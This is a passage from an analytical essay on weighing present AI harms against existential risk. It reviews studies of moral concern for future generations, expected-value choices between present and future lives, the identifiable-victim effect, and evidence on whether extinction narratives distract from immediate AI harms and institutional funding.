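A later paper, *Future generations hold the lowest moral standing* (2026), comes closer to a forced choice. Across its 15 studies, participants consistently showed less moral concern for future generations than for present-day groups that already receive little, such as marginalized people and some animals and plants. This held whether participants could give out as much concern as they liked or had to take it from one group to give it to another. It also held among people who care a great deal about future generations.

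If so, even supporters of future generations do not usually rank them above the living when asked whom they care about. Most people seem to hold the reverse of the attitude that critics of triage fear, caring less about future people than about the living. It is harder to say whether this is a bad attitude towards future people. It could reflect a judgment that they have weaker claims, as Floris argues, or just the difficulty of caring about people one can't picture.

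### One life now or ten later

People can be concerned about future lives without being willing to act on that concern. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law et al., 2024) reports six studies in which 5,095 American participants chose between lives. In the first, 246 participants chose between saving one person today for certain and taking a chance of saving ten people who would live 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now. The chance rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Trying to save the ten has the higher expected value whenever the chance exceeds 10%.

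Participants chose the ten future lives over the present life more often as the chance of saving the ten rose, and they required a higher chance the further in the future the ten were. Law et al. calculated a person's switching point only if that person switched from the present life to the future lives exactly once. Just 64 of the 246 participants did so at every time distance.

Two later studies report exact averages. In both, the person today had a 50% chance of being saved. One study compared that person with a single future person, so maximizing expected value means switching to the future person once their chance of being saved passes 50%. The other used ten future people, which lowers the switching point to 5%.

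| When the future people live | Average switching point, one future person | Average switching point, ten future people |
|---|---|---|
| In 100 years | 58.4% | 51.8% |
| In 1,000 years | 60.1% | 56.6% |
| In 10,000 years | 62.1% | 60.5% |
| In 100,000 years | 65.5% | 62.7% |
| *Expected value* | *50%* | *5%* |

When the future option could save ten people 100 years from now, participants switched to it only once it offered about 5.2 expected lives, against half an expected life today. That seems to make one present life worth about ten future ones, or twelve and a half if the future people live 100,000 years from now. But in the study with a single future person, the same calculation gives only 1.2 to 1.3 future lives. People with a settled view of what future lives are worth would not give such different answers. Participants seem mostly to have compared the two percentages and given little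 weight to whether one person or ten would live.

The researchers also reversed the task, giving the ten future people a fixed 50% chance and varying the chance for the person today. A 50% chance of saving ten people is worth five expected lives, so someone who follows expected value should choose it even over a certainty of saving the person today. Participants who switched to the present person did so, on average, once that person's chance reached 42.7% for the nearest group and 29.6% for the most distant. These averages exclude anyone who followed expected value consistently, because they would never have switched. The averages in the table instead exclude everyone who preferred saving the present person even to a certainty of saving ten.

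Participants may not have believed the stated percentages. It is hard to imagine what would give anyone a 60% chance of saving ten particular people in 100,000 years. Someone who divided the stated odds by twelve would have switched at about 60% while following expected value perfectly.

In another study of 1,803 people, Law et al. told some that experts put the chance of reducing future threats at 10% at most, and others that experts put it at 90% at most. Those given the higher figure felt slightly more moral obligation to future generations, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. An earlier experiment with 960 people found no significant effect on similar attitudes. If doubts about success reduce what people feel they owe, a person who chooses the present life may only be doubting that the rescue would work, without expressing any view about what future people are worth.

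We should read a board that chooses the future lives just as charitably, so the second premise needs evidence beyond the choice itself. The experiments show that most people don't rank lives in order of expected value, but not that most people are right. Law et al. say that their results leave the merits of longtermism open.

The pull of the present life might reflect the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to help identified people more readily, but evidence for that effect is mixed. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people who had just earned $5 gave more than twice as much after reading about a hungry girl named Rokia as after reading statistics about hunger. Maier, Wong and Feldman tried to replicate this with about 1,000 participants in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023) and found no effect. They used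 hypothetical donations, so the original result may still hold for real money. Their participants also seemed insensitive to how many people needed help, much like those who treated one future life and ten as nearly the same.

The failed replication makes it harder to dismiss sympathy for present victims as a known psychological bias. It equally weakens any argument that identified people should be helped first because the public feels strongly about them.

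### The distraction argument

The distraction argument holds that talk of human extinction draws attention and resources away from the harm AI is already doing. This is a claim about effects, so it is independent of whether a ranking insults anyone. It bears on the first premise because a public preoccupied with extinction might rank present harms lower. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the argument, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that contrasted "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with serious discussion of actual risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also said exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers. It adds that rich countries' concern with extinction can leave them "ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer ones.

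Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives have this effect on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In three experiments, they showed participants five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second they rated the outcomes' likelihood and impact, and in the third they rated all three.

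Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms. In the second, they lowered ratings of the harms' impact by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result was just short of statistical significance after correction for testing multiple hypotheses. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

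Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. On that measure, the public already ranks the risks as critics of triage would like. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and similarly argue, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize people and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for advocacy and campaign organizations, which have a practical interest in learning what moves people and perhaps also in finding that some messages work.

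People disagree about how much the experiments refute. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true." In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her wording fits the evidence better. Participants read only five headlines, far less than years of news coverage, and answered straight afterward. People can also rate every problem as serious, but their attention and money are limited.

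### What institutions fund

Most people who make the distraction argument are worried about governments, companies and funders. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but think they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They cite *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), in which Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that there is a "visibility gap" between the wide range of harms researchers have documented and the abstract, mostly hypothetical harms that influential governance initiatives concentrate on. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues attribute the gap to power, private interests and geopolitics. Their comparison is evidence that the gap exists,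 but it doesn't show that the initiatives would have attended to the documented harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they promote self-regulation, helps companies frame those debates around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

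They find little support for the first step. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation of the investment boom, and executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone worried about AI. Telling the public that their product might kill everyone would also be a strange and risky way for companies to avoid regulation. As for politicians, Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 but signed others on deepfakes.

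Newsom has since signed SB 53, so his earlier veto is now weak evidence. He has also signed two chatbot laws, so California has advanced legislation on catastrophe and on present harms together.

Britain is a harder case, because its AI Safety Institute dropped bias from its remit. A survey of public attitudes would not have detected that decision, and might have found people as worried about bias as ever. But the decision is poor evidence that talk of extinction led the institute to drop bias, since its new priorities were largely about crime and national security.

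Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention given to one cause is always taken from another. They cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction rose, and that funding for AI ethics organizations continued. This evidence rebuts the claim that present harms have vanished from view, but it doesn't show whether the organizations would have received more money if funders had been less worried about extinction. They concede that some distraction is possible, for example when a measure that helps with bias does nothing to prevent an AI takeover. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, but readers can judge the paper's arguments without trusting its authors' motives.

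A single fixed budget forces a trade-off, so there is nothing to test. If the invented fund spends its $100 million on the catastrophe project, it can't spend that money on chatbot safety, however concerned the board and the public may be about both. Whether the whole field faces the same trade-off depends on where the money comes from. A donor who would otherwise have bought a yacht takes nothing from present victims by funding work on extinction. But a foundation that closes its program on algorithmic bias to pay for that work clearly does. Researchers could learn more by comparing grant records and staff lists from before and after such changes than by running another survey.

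The experts whom institutions consult don't divide into two clear camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who each chose, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. These leading risks mix harms that have already begun with much larger ones that may follow, so an institution that took this advice would have trouble deciding which of its programs distracted from the others.

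### The people at the bottom of the ranking

None of these studies set out to recruit people whom AI had harmed, or their families. Participants judged hospital administrators, grandmothers, car companies and headlines, usually as onlookers who had lost nothing. Evidence about how present victims read AI priorities comes from individuals such as Matthew Raine, who asked for whom the stakes were low. His testimony is good evidence of how one father heard one remark, but it can't show how many others would hear it that way or whether a different explanation would have changed their minds.

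An experiment could partly test whether the ranking itself offends people or only the reason given for it. Researchers could describe the same grant decision to people who had been wrongly arrested or bereaved, and vary only the board's explanation. Some would read that the board knew nothing about chatbots, some that it could save more people elsewhere and regretted not helping these victims, and some that deaths from chatbots were a rounding error. If the first two explanations offended participants as much as the third, that would suggest the ranking itself was insulting. If only the third offended them, better explanations might meet most of the expressive objection, though not the dignitary one. The researchers would have to approach bereaved families carefully, since asking a parent to rate the phrase "rounding error" could easily be insulting too.
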